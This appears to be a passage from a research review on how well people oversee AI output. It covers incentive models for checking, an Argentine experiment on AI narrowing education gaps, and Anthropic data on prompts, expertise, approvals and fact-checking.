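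Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Suppose an effort of e catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the supervisor e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct answer. With an error rate of 10%, effort e raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.1e, so the supervisor does best by choosing e = 0.1R. To get half the errors caught, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer. The required payment rises to 50 at an error rate of 1% and 500 at 0.1%. They show that under any payment that rises linearly with accuracy, the minimum cost grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. More elaborate schemes might slow the increase, but the cost still grows without limit as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

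In their solution, the employer plants errors in a small share of the AI's answers and pays the supervisor a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the supervisor again chooses an effort of 0.5, however accurate the AI is, and the bonuses cost the employer an average of only 0.25 per task. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, or supervisors will look only for the planted ones. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers who respond to incentives exactly as they do in the theory, but real people may respond differently.

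Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a firm could also reasonably delay adopting the AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last idea has a precedent in 2020 work by Athey and colleagues, cited in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In that work, organisations may hold back investment in an AI's reliability so that workers keep gathering information themselves.

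Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Huang and colleagues' model shows why this would help. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate overall, but all its errors fall in a fifth of the tasks and the worker can recognise which fifth. The error rate in that fifth is 25%, and the α needed to make checking worthwhile drops from 1.25 to 0.25. Recognising the risky tasks might take domain expertise, so expertise could help even someone who is no better than others at examining a particular answer.

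Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives matter. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's over-reliance on AI to a lack of reward for the effort of verifying or overriding it, and concludes that neither better AI nor more training can solve the problem alone. Bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint results of people and AI, but they also increased mental load, and participants completed fewer tasks. Ordinary chatbot users receive no bonus, so their motive to check has to come from what they stand to lose.

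### Wrong beliefs and too little time

Huang and colleagues extend the model to workers who misjudge the AI's accuracy and choose based on that mistaken belief. If the AI is right 65% of the time but workers believe it is right 70% of the time, the worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1 now delegates everything, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. This time the worker is also worse off, with utility falling from 3.5 to 3.1.

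Larger mistakes about the AI's accuracy can cancel out the benefit of being able to check. A worker with β = 0.5 and α = 1 who thinks the 65%-accurate AI is right 95% of the time will not check, and their success rate drops from 80% to 65%, the same as for someone who cannot check. Underestimating the AI is less dangerous in this model. It leads more workers to do the task by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but also gives up some of the gains.

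Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a model where people divide limited effort among many projects. If they overrate the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI lowers their total output. If they underrate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Underrating the AI can even raise the firm's profit, because a sceptical worker takes more care than a well-informed one. People may also be wrong about themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Schooling could plausibly affect people's beliefs about both the AI and themselves, and measurements of calibration among doctors and teachers give some idea of how wrong such beliefs can be.

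Another extension limits the worker's time. If the budget is 0.6 units of effort per task, only workers with a β of at least 0.88 can do everything by hand. The others must delegate at least some of their work, and those with a low α will do so without checking. A shortage of time also narrows the gap between good and poor checkers. With β = 0.5 and only 0.2 units of effort available, the worker with α = 1 succeeds 72.5% of the time and the worker with α = 0.5 about 69%, a gap of about three points instead of nearly five. Patent examiners respond to time pressure in much the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research in which examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

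### Where schooling might enter

None of this shows that α rises with schooling. Huang and colleagues take checking ability as given. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) let skill depend on how people use AI and find that more assistance can then reduce productivity. This raises the possibility that people lose the ability to check over time. Whether graduates have a higher α than other people would have to be measured.

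In the model, education can also create a gap in the quality of finished work that has nothing to do with catching errors. Suppose schooling raises β from 0.5 to 0.8 but leaves α at 0.1 for everyone. With the 65%-accurate AI, the less educated worker delegates and succeeds 65% of the time, while the more educated one works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. They differ by ten points although neither checks anything. If the AI improves to 70%, both delegate everything and the gap disappears.

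Measuring α directly is also difficult. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate it with 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, counting a case as a success only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. The clinician succeeded on 45% of cases alone and just under 40% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded on 37%. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, after removing the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI. They removed those cases because their model assumes that nobody rejects a right answer, so their α ignores false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the clinician chose the best possible amount of checking, so it treats a low detection rate as low ability even if the cause was fatigue or misplaced trust.

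## The Argentine experiment: the same assistant for more and less educated adults

The model of checking predicts that AI can shrink the gap in finished work between two people who differ greatly in how well they check. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) observed a shrinking gap between more and less educated adults in Argentina in late 2025. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, they gave 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 a business problem and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Most earlier experiments compared stronger and weaker workers within one occupation or firm, where hiring had already made people's schooling similar.

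The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school and completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of a degree, and 71% of them had finished one. Moving the dividing line between the groups barely changed the results. Everyone in the sample had finished secondary school, so the experiment cannot show how people with less schooling would do.

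The experiment randomly assigned access to the assistant but not university education, so differences between the education groups may come from anything that accompanies schooling.

### The task and the marking

Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss with a short report attached. In one of three versions, the boss runs a burger delivery business and wants to know why customers of the North branch complain about delays. He asks whether the delivery platform is to blame, whether North has had more orders than the South branch, and what else in the report matters. In the report, couriers take about as long at both branches, but the kitchen takes 29 minutes to prepare an order at North and 18 at South. A staff table shows that North's two grill cooks have worked there for an average of two weeks, compared with four months at South. The participant had to reply with a diagnosis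 and a remedy.

The report contained everything needed for an answer, so experience in the restaurant trade gave little advantage. Domain expertise is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the groups, but the effect of schooling still can't be separated from that of general reasoning ability.

The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had the report but not the boss's email, so users had to tell it what the boss wanted to know. A short tutorial demonstrated this with a practice exercise in which typing "Solve the task" got no useful answer. Participants also learned that they could paste the assistant's text into their reply without penalty. The top third of each group earned a gift card worth about 18 dollars, or roughly fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage.

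Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, marked every reply ten times, and the researchers averaged the marks. Content counted for two thirds and writing for one third, and a remedy earned nothing unless it addressed the root cause. Because an AI marker might favour AI prose, two economics students also marked 117 of the replies, without knowing who had used the assistant. The average of their marks correlated at 0.95 with the AI's. The students used the same detailed marking guide as the AI, so the agreement confirms that the AI applied the guide properly, but not that the guide measures what a real boss would value.

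### A gap that shrank by three quarters

The scores below are in standard deviations (SD), with the less educated group's average without AI set to zero.

| Result | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0 | 1.242 | 0.548 | 1.382 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
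| Follow-up test without AI | 0 | 0.171 | 0.300 | 0.371 |

Access to the assistant raised the overall score by 1.242 SD in the less educated group and 0.834 SD in the more educated one. The gap between the groups fell from 0.548 to 0.139 SD, and less educated people with the assistant far outscored more educated people without it. The gap narrowed by about the same proportion in content as in writing, so the assistant improved more than people's prose.

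The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount, but its remaining size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD, so the true gap could be zero, or it could be more than half its original size. A difference persisted at the top of the scale, where 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10 with the assistant's help.

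Part of the remaining gap may be due to people who had the assistant but didn't use it. Among the less educated, 81% used it, compared with 86% of the more educated. An estimated 13% of the group without access also appear to have used AI secretly. After allowing for both, using the assistant seems to have raised a less educated person's performance by nearly 1.8 SD. If the less educated had used it at the same rate as the more educated, their average might have been about 0.08 SD higher, more than half of the remaining gap. This estimate is rough because people who didn't use the assistant might have gained less from it than those who did.

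### What people could explain afterwards

After sending their reply, participants lost access to the assistant and answered three more questions for pay. In the first, worth half the marks, the boss had not yet read the email and asked what was causing the problem. The other two were multiple-choice questions about the chart and the facts in the report.

Less educated people who had used the assistant earlier did 0.171 SD better than those who had not. The more educated gained 0.071 SD, which is not significantly different from zero. The measured gap between the two education groups fell from 0.300 to 0.200 SD, but their gains do not differ significantly, so this test does not establish that the gap narrowed. The results do count against the worry that people who had help would later be less able to explain the problem than those who had worked alone.

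All of the gain came from the open question, which people could answer by remembering the assistant's diagnosis. On the multiple-choice questions, both groups did slightly but not significantly worse after having access to the assistant, and the education gap stayed at 0.21 SD. These questions depended more on having read the report, which a user would have to do to notice that a diagnosis was wrong, so they are the closest this experiment comes to measuring something that checking requires.

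Cruces and colleagues also divided the people with access according to how long they spent on the task and how much of it they asked the assistant about, in each case splitting them at the median. Their estimates imply these average scores, with the less educated group first in each pair:

| Time spent | Share of the task they asked about | Score on the task | Score on the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
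| Longer | Larger | 1.84 / 1.90 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Shorter | Larger | 1.90 / 2.02 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| Longer | Smaller | 0.80 / 1.06 | 0.36 / 0.63 |
| Shorter | Smaller | 0.56 / 0.55 | −0.24 / −0.10 |

People who asked for a lot of help and finished quickly handed in work as good as anyone's but could explain little of it minutes later. They made up 21% of the less educated group and 24% of the more educated one, so more educated people were evidently no less likely to delegate the task this way.

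Among these quick delegators, the two education groups also did about equally badly on the follow-up. Among people who asked for just as much help but took longer, the more educated did much better. Schooling may help people learn from an AI's answer if they try to follow it, much as it seems to have helped Indian farmers learn more from each season with the new seeds. But participants chose their own pace, and people who take their time may differ from others in many ways. Each average is also based on only about 50 to 90 people.

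### How the two groups used the assistant

Of the 562 people with access, 471 used the assistant. The more and less educated users wrote similar amounts, about three messages and 800 characters per person, and both groups asked for help with about 61% of the task.

The two groups differed slightly in the kind of instructions they gave. The researchers had an AI model label each conversation and combined some of the labels into two indices. The first measures guidance on reasoning, which includes asking the assistant to support its claims with data, cross-check sources or weigh several remedies, and giving it context such as the boss's email. The more educated group scored 0.174 SD higher on this index, which is significant only at the 10% level. The second measures guidance on the draft, such as what tone to take or which evidence to keep. The difference there was 0.066 SD, which could easily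 be chance. In a March 2026 draft, Cruces and colleagues had reported differences of 0.183 and 0.145 SD. Both versions use the same 471 conversations, so the second difference evidently depends on how the conversations are scored.

The evidence is stronger for two other differences. More educated adults were more likely to develop their request over several substantial messages (22% against 14%). Less educated adults were more likely to submit a reply written entirely by the AI (70% against 60%), while more educated adults more often paraphrased the AI's text or mixed it with their own writing.

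Users who pasted the AI's text whole scored about 0.1 SD higher on average than those who mixed it with their own writing, and about 0.75 SD higher than those who paraphrased it. When an assistant is usually right, rewriting its answer can make it worse as well as better. Pasting also does not prove that someone accepted the answer uncritically, because a careful person might compare it with the report, find nothing wrong and paste it.

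The best predictor of a user's score was how much of the task they asked about, which alone accounts for 42% of the variation in scores. This was the same in both groups, which helps explain why the gap narrowed so much. Guidance on reasoning matters much less. Even if its whole association with scores were causal, the difference in guidance between the groups would explain only about 0.04 SD of the remaining gap.

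That association may well not be causal. Everyone with access received the same tutorial on prompting but chose how far to follow it, and those who gave fuller instructions may also have read more carefully or cared more about the prize. The more educated were also more likely to have used AI before (77%, compared with 68% of the less educated), and people can learn from experience alone to supply context and build up a request in stages. But schooling may lead people into jobs where they start using AI early, in which case comparing only people with equal experience would hide part of schooling's effect. Usage records for Claude, which cover far more conversations, provide separate evidence on the education level of prompts and on experience.

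### Good results and undetected errors

The experiment's main limit as evidence about oversight is that Cruces and colleagues planted no errors in the assistant's answers, so they could not measure how many errors each group caught. They measured the quality of work done with a mostly helpful assistant. Among people with access to it, 16% of the less educated and 12% of the more educated failed to find the root cause, but these rates do not measure oversight either, because some of those people never opened the assistant and others may not have asked it the right question.

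We can learn little from the scores about how well people resist wrong advice, as the formula for final accuracy given earlier shows. Suppose that 50% of the less educated and 65% of the more educated would find the root cause working alone, which is close to the actual figures. Suppose also that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and that people in both groups who are wrong take its correct advice 90% of the time. Apart from their accuracy working alone, the groups can then differ only in how often they give up a correct view when the assistant is wrong.

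| How often the more educated give up a correct view for wrong advice (less educated: 90%) | Less educated right in the end | More educated right in the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 5.4 points |

In the second row, the more educated hold on to a correct view 70% of the time and the less educated only 10%, yet the gap in results is small because the assistant is seldom wrong. Cruces and colleagues measured a gap of 4.0 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from their data. That requires tests with planted errors, which other researchers have run on members of the public.

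### Studies in which AI did not level results

Cruces and colleagues report that Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), in *No Great Equalizer*, tested a broader sample, representative of working-age people in Britain, and found no gap for AI to close, because those with more education did no better than others when working without AI. The Argentine team had designed and piloted its task to be challenging for less educated people. Its finding that AI closed three quarters of the gap therefore applies to tasks on which schooling already gives people an advantage, and the British result suggests that not all tasks are like that.

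Two other experiments found that AI widened gaps between stronger and weaker performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and it usually offered three to five suggestions. The other half received links to business-training guides. Otis and colleagues detected no average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

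Stronger and weaker performers sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar topics and received similar advice, but reported making different changes. Among weaker performers, those with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger performers showed no such increase, and those with the assistant described more specific changes. One, who ran a barber shop, asked how to cope with blackouts and turned to solar power. Otis and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions varied in quality and that stronger performers were better at choosing among them. The organisers had warned all users that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully before acting on it, but this was evidently not enough to protect the weaker performers.

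This explanation is less certain than the result. In an earlier abstract, posted by the SIE Workshop, the researchers said that weaker performers did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks. They changed the explanation after further analysis of the same experiment, and nobody has yet tested the current one on new data.

The other experiment took place at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. For *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) had 142 undergraduates debate public policy one-on-one. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare, but then had to speak and answer their opponent without a ChatGPT script. Three judges marked each recording. ChatGPT had no clear effect on the average mark, but it raised the marks of students on merit scholarships by 11.8%. Other students' marks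 rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

Only about 20 of the students held scholarships, so the estimate for them could be far off. The pattern has some support from the fact that students who had done well in the first round also gained more than those who had done badly. However, Roldán-Monés gives their gain as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another.

Neither experiment measures the effect of schooling. Otis and colleagues divided owners by how well their businesses were doing, and 90% of the owners had at least started college. Roldán-Monés compared undergraduates with one another. The results could apply to differences in schooling if people with more schooling tend to have the kind of judgement that helped the stronger performers, but the experiments provide no evidence that they do.

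### Does it matter whether the answer can be copied?

Roldán-Monés suggests that the type of task could explain why these results differ. In predictable written tasks, weaker performers can paste the AI's answer and do at least as well as the AI. When people have to select from the AI's output and use it in a live exchange, those with better knowledge and judgement benefit more.

Several findings fit the idea that AI helps less skilled or less educated users more when they can copy its output than when they must judge it. In Argentina, 64% of users submitted nothing but the AI's text, and the gap between more and less educated adults narrowed. Among 5,172 customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised the output of less skilled agents by 30 to 34% and that of the most experienced very little. Roldán-Monés notes that these agents mostly pasted its replies.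 In the debate experiment, ChatGPT helped students without scholarships state their position clearly, which depends on structure that a speaker can copy from ChatGPT. But it did not improve the credibility of their evidence, on which scholarship students improved a great deal. Presenting credible evidence requires a speaker to tell good material from bad, and ChatGPT was known at the time for inventing references.

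The Kenyan results fit less well. Advice to cut prices is as easy to follow as advice about solar power, and the weaker owners seem to have followed it, but some of the suggestions were bad for their particular business. The Argentine assistant had the report from which the correct diagnosis followed, so its first answer was usually good enough to submit. Whether people can use an answer as it stands is separate from whether the answer is right, and these experiments varied both at once. If the Argentine assistant had often been wrong, pasting its answers would have harmed the people who did it most, who were disproportionately the less educated.

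Programming is a harder case for the copying explanation, because code is easy to paste. Cruces and colleagues cite two large studies with opposite results. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant helped the less experienced more. Daniotti and colleagues analyzed data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among the experienced. An explanation based only on the form of the AI's output cannot account for both results. Programmers also choose what to build and which suggestions to keep, and experience may matter more when they set their own tasks.

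An economist's objection to the levelling experiments supports the same conclusion. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments reveal little about inequality between occupations or between junior and senior staff, because they give everyone the same tasks and people in these groups usually do different work. In Welch's terms, a fixed task removes much of the allocative effect, since the researcher has already decided what is worth doing. The Kenyan owners had to decide that for themselves, and the stronger performers among them gained.

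A better version of the explanation is therefore that AI evens out results when its first answer is usually right and complete, and gives an advantage to people with good judgement when it offers a mixture of suggestions and the right choice depends on circumstances. This fits the Argentine, Kenyan and Spanish results, but an explanation devised after the fact can easily fit three results. The experiments also differed in country, AI model and outcome, which ranged from a mark for a reply written in ten minutes to profits over several months. None of them tested the explanation directly by giving more and less educated people the same problems, sometimes with one correct answer to paste and sometimes with several suggestions of uneven quality.

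## Claude's usage records: education levels, experience and success

Everyone in the Argentine experiment had the same problem to solve, whereas the Anthropic Economic Index analyzes the company's records of people bringing Claude their own problems. The January 2026 edition reports a nearly perfect correlation between the education level of people's prompts and that of Claude's responses, which looks like strong evidence that education matters.

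### What "human education" measures

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each of a million conversations, randomly sampled from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer website. One question was how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompt, which Appel and colleagues call "human education". Claude also estimated the years needed to understand its own response, and judged whether it had completed the task. Prompts and responses both averaged 12.2 years, about the end of secondary school, and Claude judged 67% of conversations successful.

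Nobody recorded the users' own schooling, and it may not match the level of education needed to understand their prompts. A professor may ask for a pancake recipe in words a ten-year-old could follow, and a tenant who left school at sixteen may paste in a solicitor's letter that takes a degree to understand.

Appel and colleagues compared the measure with American data on workers' education, and found that prompts rated higher tend to involve tasks from occupations in which more people have a bachelor's degree. This is good evidence that the measure reflects how demanding a task is, but weak evidence that it reflects the user's own education, since a tenant can ask Claude to interpret a lease, which is a lawyer's task. They use it to measure human skill in one chapter and as their main measure of task complexity in another. They also compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on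 a small set of conversations, and describe their measures as right in direction but not exact.

### Do better prompts get better answers?

Appel and colleagues averaged the education levels of prompts and responses for each place and found that the two had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. They took this to suggest that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be". They wrote that Claude can give sophisticated answers but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated, so countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit from AI.

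The correlation between the education needed to understand prompts and responses has simpler explanations. A prompt and its response share a topic, so a question about contract law and its answer will both take more education to understand than a pancake recipe and the request for it, regardless of who asks. Claude also rated both texts. If it overrates text with technical vocabulary, it will overrate the prompt and the response together, which raises the correlation.

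Averaging can raise the correlation much further. Suppose each country's mix of topics gives its prompts and responses the same typical level, which varies between countries with an SD of one year. Individual prompts and responses scatter around that level independently of each other, with an SD of three years. The correlation across individual conversations is then only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging 200 conversations per country, the minimum in Appel and colleagues' country charts, reduces the variance of the scatter from 9 to 9/200, or 0.045. The correlation between countries' average prompt and response levels is then 1/1.045, or 0.96.

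The latest edition of the index, from June 2026, partly answers this objection (Anthropic, 2026). It reports a correlation of 0.87 across conversations, so averaging is not the main reason for the link. The shared topic and the shared rater could still contribute to it. The average prompt for an academic paper took more than 16 years of education to understand, and the average prompt for a recipe fewer than ten, so the kind of task makes a large difference by itself.

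The June figures also weaken the claim that Claude matches the user's level. Its responses were about a year above the prompts on average. The gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.7 for apps and websites, but about zero for academic papers, possibly because people paste in drafts already in an academic style. A correlation between the two levels does not measure this gap, since it would be just as high if every response were five years above its prompt.

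A response that takes more education to understand is not necessarily better, even if sophisticated prompts do cause sophisticated responses. The tenant, for example, needs the correct notice period in plain words. In the January data, Claude judged itself successful on 70% of tasks whose prompts required less than a secondary education and on 66% of those at college level, presumably because the college-level tasks were harder. To test whether better prompts get better answers, researchers would have to give Claude the same problem in prompts of different levels and mark the results. In Argentina, where everyone had the same problem, more educated adults gave only slightly fuller guidance on reasoning.

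### When countries and individuals point in opposite directions

Appel and colleagues also found that success rates were lower in countries with higher prompt levels, but higher in US states with higher prompt levels. The link across states was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for income per head, task length, the purpose of conversations and several other measures. They suggest that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks.

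An invented example shows how this could happen. Two countries have 100 users each, and people in country B bring Claude harder tasks.

| Country | Successes among users with less schooling | Successes among users with more schooling | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (easier tasks) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 77% |
| B (harder tasks) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 58% |
| Both together | 70 of 100 (70%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 67.5% |

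Within each country, users with more schooling have a success rate ten percentage points higher than those with less. Yet the more educated country's success rate is 19 points lower than the other's, and when we pool all 200 users, those with more schooling have a rate five points lower. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Inferring differences between individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

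Group averages can also make a real benefit look larger than it is. If country B had the easier tasks instead, its success rate would be 83% and country A's 52%. That 31-point gap would be three times the difference schooling makes within either country.

A country's Claude users are also unrepresentative of its population. Where few people use Claude, those who do are often technical specialists or students, so their prompts may be more advanced than the country's level of schooling would suggest. Differences between countries' average prompts therefore partly reflect how widely Claude is used in each.

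The result for US states does not prove that education is irrelevant, though. There are only 50 places to compare and many of the measures are closely related, so the data can hardly separate their effects. Education may also act through some of the controls, such as how many decisions people hand over to Claude.

### Longer-standing users succeed more often

The theory developed from farming predicts that people learn to use a new tool through experience. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), the March edition of the index, compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. In a sample from February 2026, the longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

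Longer-standing users might have brought easier tasks. Anthropic therefore compared users within narrowly defined types of request, such as financial valuations of particular companies, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. When it also allowed for the Claude model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, the difference rose to about 4 points. Longer-standing users were also more likely to refine their work over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a task outright.

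Anthropic considers these results consistent with learning by doing, but accepts that early users may have been different from the start. It also found that the education level of prompts rises by almost a year for every additional year since sign-up. A year of using Claude is unlikely to teach as much as a year at school, so this probably has more to do with who signed up early and what they do for a living. AI research and start-up fundraising are among the requests with the longest-standing users, while haikus and sports scores attract the newest. Comparing people who make the same type of request removes much of that difference, but two people who ask for a company valuation may still know very different amounts about finance.

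Survivorship is another problem, because people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Suppose 100 people sign up, and Claude succeeds 80% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest, an average of 70%. Within six months, half of the less successful group leave, so the average among the remaining 75 people rises to 73.3% even though nobody has improved. New users who arrive in the same mix still average 70%, which puts the longer-standing users 3.3 points ahead. Anthropic found a similar difference within the same type of request.

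Some of the controls may hide real learning, however. Experienced users may have learned which tasks Claude does well, and comparing users within the same task leaves out that skill. Account age is also a crude measure of experience, since someone may rarely use an old account or open a new one after years with another chatbot. Following the same people from their first conversation would separate learning from selection much better, and Anthropic expects to be able to do this as it collects more data.

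### When Claude judges its own success

The more serious difficulty for oversight is that the index measures success by having Claude judge from the transcript whether it completed the task. If a tenant believes a false claim and thanks Claude for it, the conversation looks like a success, while a tenant who spots the mistake and objects leaves evidence of failure in the transcript.

Suppose two people each receive 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. One accepts everything. The other notices ten of the errors, gets Claude to correct five and gives up on the other five. If Claude as judge misses every error the user missed, it will count 100 successes for the first person and 95 for the second, although the first ends up with 80 right answers and the second with 85. Claude probably catches some errors on a second reading, which would reduce the distortion.

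Outside researchers have limited ways to study such problems. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI labs hold most of the data on real use and that their published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. It ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data.

### Expertise in coding sessions

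Programming provides better evidence of success, because code either passes its tests or fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits files and runs programs. A session counted as a "verified success" only if Claude judged that the session had achieved the user's goal and the transcript contained a concrete sign of this, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation.

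Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Sessions by novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures are adjusted for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

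The differences were also large in sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Recovering from such problems is close to what oversight capacity means, so these figures suggest that domain expertise may improve it.

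Claude based the expertise rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The rating therefore partly measures how well users oversaw Claude in that session, so we would expect users rated as experts to succeed more often even if their knowledge of the subject made no difference. How the session went could also affect the rating. If a session goes badly and Claude repeatedly corrects the user's assumptions, the same exchange makes the user look like a novice and the session look like a failure.

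A comparison by occupation has less of this problem, because Claude inferred people's jobs from clues such as their files and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Professional training in software therefore seems to have made only a modest difference, although people from other fields who choose a coding tool are probably unusually comfortable with technology. Managers did slightly better than software professionals. Anthropic says they may be skilled at directing others, or may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for, which counts as verification.

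People with long careers also seem to rate AI's abilities lower. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, reported in the June edition of the index, Anthropic asked what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of work experience gave a share roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. They may notice faults that beginners miss, or their jobs may include more work that AI cannot do.

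### Approving without looking

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which presents the figure as a sign that many people click without reading. That is plausible, but Anthropic was using the figure to justify a product that asks for permission less often. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve. To tell careful users from careless ones, we would need to know how many requests were harmful and how often users approved them.

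Experience seems to change how people supervise. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Both articles cover the same Anthropic study. Someone who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong may catch more errors than someone who approves every step out of habit, but whether people interrupt at the right moments can't be judged from how often they interrupt.

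Even people who know the technology well can lack the time to check everything it produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

### How often people question Claude

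*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looks in conversations for evidence that users check Claude's output. Claude classified 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced something like an app, code or a document. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

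| What the user did | All conversations | Claude produced an app, code or document | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

When Claude produced finished-looking work, users gave more instructions but questioned the result less, and they were 40% less likely to check facts. With samples this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

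One possible explanation is that polish makes people trust the work. Anthropic offers two others: factual precision may matter less for a web page design than for a legal analysis, and people may check the work outside the conversation by running an app or showing a draft to a colleague. The index cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could by giving people the same wrong answer once as rough notes and once as a polished document.

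The 8.7% also doesn't measure how often people check. The chat doesn't show when a user opens the official tenancy guidance in another tab, and a user who already knows a claim is true has no reason to mention it. Many conversations, such as those about a poem, contain few facts to check. The figure is therefore compatible with the survey by Warren and colleagues, in which nearly everyone reported checking at least some of the time. Questioning Claude's reasoning often means asking Claude to explain itself, which is not independent verification.

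Anthropic advises users to keep refining their requests, because people who did so questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for others. But the two behaviors partly overlap, since someone who objects to an answer and gets a revised one is also refining the work over several exchanges. Encouraging people to write more messages might therefore not make them any more critical.

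The index does not divide users by schooling or expertise, so it cannot show whether educated people question Claude more often. Anthropic planned to compare new users with experienced ones in later work.

### Why practised users find checking hard

Anthropic had an AI interviewer talk to 129 people who had registered for one of its AI courses at Claude Academy, to learn about checks made outside the chat (*How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic, 2026). Most used AI daily and had at least six months' experience. 51% described comparing AI output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, their own data or another person. Anthropic also counts asking a second AI as an outside check, but this is weaker because the two systems may have learned the same mistake.

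Sixty-two participants named something that made it hard to judge Claude's work, most commonly a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected the most common obstacle to be a lack of time. Some people without a technical background said Claude led them through software projects in which they could not tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's advice.

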